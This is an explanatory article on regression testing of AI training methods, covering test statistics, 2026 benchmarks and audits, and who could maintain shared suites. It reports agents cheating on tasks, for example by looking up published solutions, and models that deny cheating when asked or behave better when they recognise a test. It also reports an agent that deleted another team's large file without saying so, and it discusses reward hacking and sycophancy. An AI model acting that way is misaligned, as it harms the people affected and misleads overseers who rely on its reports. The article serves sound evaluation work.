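The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but developers can give both models the same prompts and count the cases where only one fails. Suppose the old model fails 10 of 500 prompts and the new one fails 20. If the samples are treated as separate, the difference is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.06). But if both models failed the same nine prompts, the new model has 11 new failures and fixes only one of the old model's failures. That imbalance is much less likely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006).

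Prompts built from one template can mislead in the other direction, because a model that fails one of them will probably fail others. The effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 1,140 prompts from 20 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the test is only about as informative as 173 independent prompts.

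A suite of many tests also raises false alarms. If 20 independent tests each use the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

With the Bonferroni correction, each test uses a significance level of 0.25%, and detecting the rise from 2% to 4% takes about 2,170 prompts per model instead of 1,140. Rerunning only the tests that raised an alarm, with new prompts, takes fewer prompts. If a fault counts only when both the original test and the rerun detect it, the chance of a false alarm in the suite falls to about 5%, but the chance of detecting a real fault also falls, from 80% to 64%, unless the rerun uses more prompts.

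For an algorithm, a similar formula gives the number of training runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, detecting an average difference of $\delta$ between two methods takes about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each. DPO's accuracy in Li's 20-variant study had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With that much variation, a two-point difference needs more than 20 runs of each method. Five runs can reliably detect only differences of about twice the standard deviation, or 4.5 points here. That is enough for a large effect, such as answers that double in length, but not for a slight increase in flattery. This is another reason to plant faults, since a planted fault can make a weakness large enough to detect with a few runs.

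### Suites in use in 2026

Several suites compare successive models but do not isolate the effect of the training algorithm. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) compares a current code-writing model with its proposed replacement on correctness, code quality and speed. In its tests, fine-tuning on data from several programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%.

The broadest public example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan publishes new models' results on 17 benchmarks, including tests for sycophancy and reward hacking, two of the faults that recur in preference learning. The reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage.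 The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Across 25 scenarios and 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker can also show change between versions, such as the drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Smaller differences are less certain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats are little help in predicting how a model would behave in a different scenario.

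These results do not show which training method prevents cheating, because the models differ in size, data, judges and much else, and their developers publish few of the details.

Developers also run automated behavioural audits, in which models do much of the testing. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, uses one model to play the user and simulate tools, and another to grade the resulting conversations for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy. The model playing the user can follow up on a suspicious answer, so an audit may find faults that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But this also makes two versions of a model harder to compare, because they don't face identical conversations. OpenAI's replayed conversations fall between audits and fixed lists, with realistic prompts that stay the same for every model.

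### Objections to fixed tests

Regression suites cover only known faults. No ordinary suite would have counted mentions of goblins before OpenAI's staff noticed them. But a test for a symptom can still detect a problem whose cause is new. Measuring the share of answers that hit the length limit would have revealed the problem in on-policy distillation, whether it came from repetition, padding or mismatched end tokens.

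New faults can also become new tests. Zhou recommends adding successful attacks by red teams (people who deliberately try to make a system fail) to the regression suite. User complaints are another source. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 328 of them as sycophancy and 1,566 as overeagerness, and rated 121 as severe. The reports are unverified and the sample is not representative, so they are better for finding test cases than for estimating how common a fault is.

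**Developers train against the tests.** This can happen without anyone copying the test, as when OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data. But it also sells private evaluations, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers safety teams findings to inform "RLHF, and post-training safety work". A model could therefore learn to handle the kinds of attack Gray Swan uses without seeing the benchmark. The best protection is a second set of tests, with a different grader, that nobody uses for training or for choosing between checkpoints.

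Regression tests are supposed to be easy to pass, so they remain useful even when nearly all models score close to 100%. A rise in failures from 2% to 4% is still informative. Capability benchmarks with scores that high are no longer useful for ranking models. High scores on a regression test are less of a danger than a model that passes by cheating.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest successes. Britain's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most of the models denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Anyone running a regression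 suite for agents therefore has to inspect a sample of passes as well as the failures, and cannot rely on the model's own account of whether it cheated.

Models may recognise a test and behave better than they would with real users. Even when they don't recognise it, their behaviour can depend heavily on cues in the prompt. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. A test that warns against misconduct may therefore underestimate how often a model misbehaves without a warning.

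The objection that models may behave differently when tested applies less to tests of a training algorithm. KL divergence, entropy and the log-probability of a fixed answer are calculated from the model's probabilities, and a small experimental model is unlikely to change those probabilities because it is being evaluated. For finished models, replaying real conversations removes some of the signs of an artificial test.

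### When small models mislead

A suite is practical only if most of its models are small, but small models can give the wrong ranking of training methods, as they did for SimPO in Li's study. Li advises developers to repeat comparisons at the model size they intend to use.

Small models are more useful for showing that a method can cause a fault than for predicting how severe it will be. The likelihood displacement that Razin found varied greatly with the model and the words involved. In Rafailov's tests of DPO and its relatives, the smallest models deteriorated fastest, so a small-scale test for overoptimisation may be stricter than necessary.

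Tests on weak models could also miss faults that depend on skill. A weak model may be unable to search a computer for an answer key, so it will pass a test for cheating that a stronger model would fail. Tests for these faults need to use capable models.

A practical compromise is to run the full suite on small models, repeat the clearest failures and a few runs that showed no failure at an intermediate size, and log the same measurements during the final training run. If answer length rises at each size, the developer has good reason to act before the final run, but if it rises at one size and falls at another, the small models are a poor guide to that failure.

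### Who would maintain a shared suite

Someone would have to store the models and data, repair the software, replace tests that no longer work and decide when to add a test for a new fault. Academic groups could run the tests on small models. Li released the code, settings and raw results as a shared benchmark, and researchers can add a new algorithm to it by writing only the loss function. That benchmark measures accuracy, so most of the faults in the table would need further tests. The maintainers of widely used open-source training libraries could also run the suite before adding an algorithm, so that people choosing a method would see the results.

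Public suites cannot test algorithms that companies keep secret. The developer would have to run the tests itself or give an outside assessor access to its training software. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims and make the methods more independent. Regression tests of training methods would fit well in such assessments, but companies would have to give assessors more access than they need to test the finished product.

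Independence also depends on funding. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. The maintainers of a shared suite could reduce such conflicts by publishing its small-model experiments in full, so that anyone could repeat them, and leaving only the private prompts to an outside assessor.

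Whoever runs the suite has to set the consequences of a failure before seeing the results. Zhou recommends rules that connect each threshold to an action, such as further review or a blocked release. For a new training algorithm, a rule could stop the large run after a failed test until someone finds the cause or shows that the fault does not occur at the intended size.
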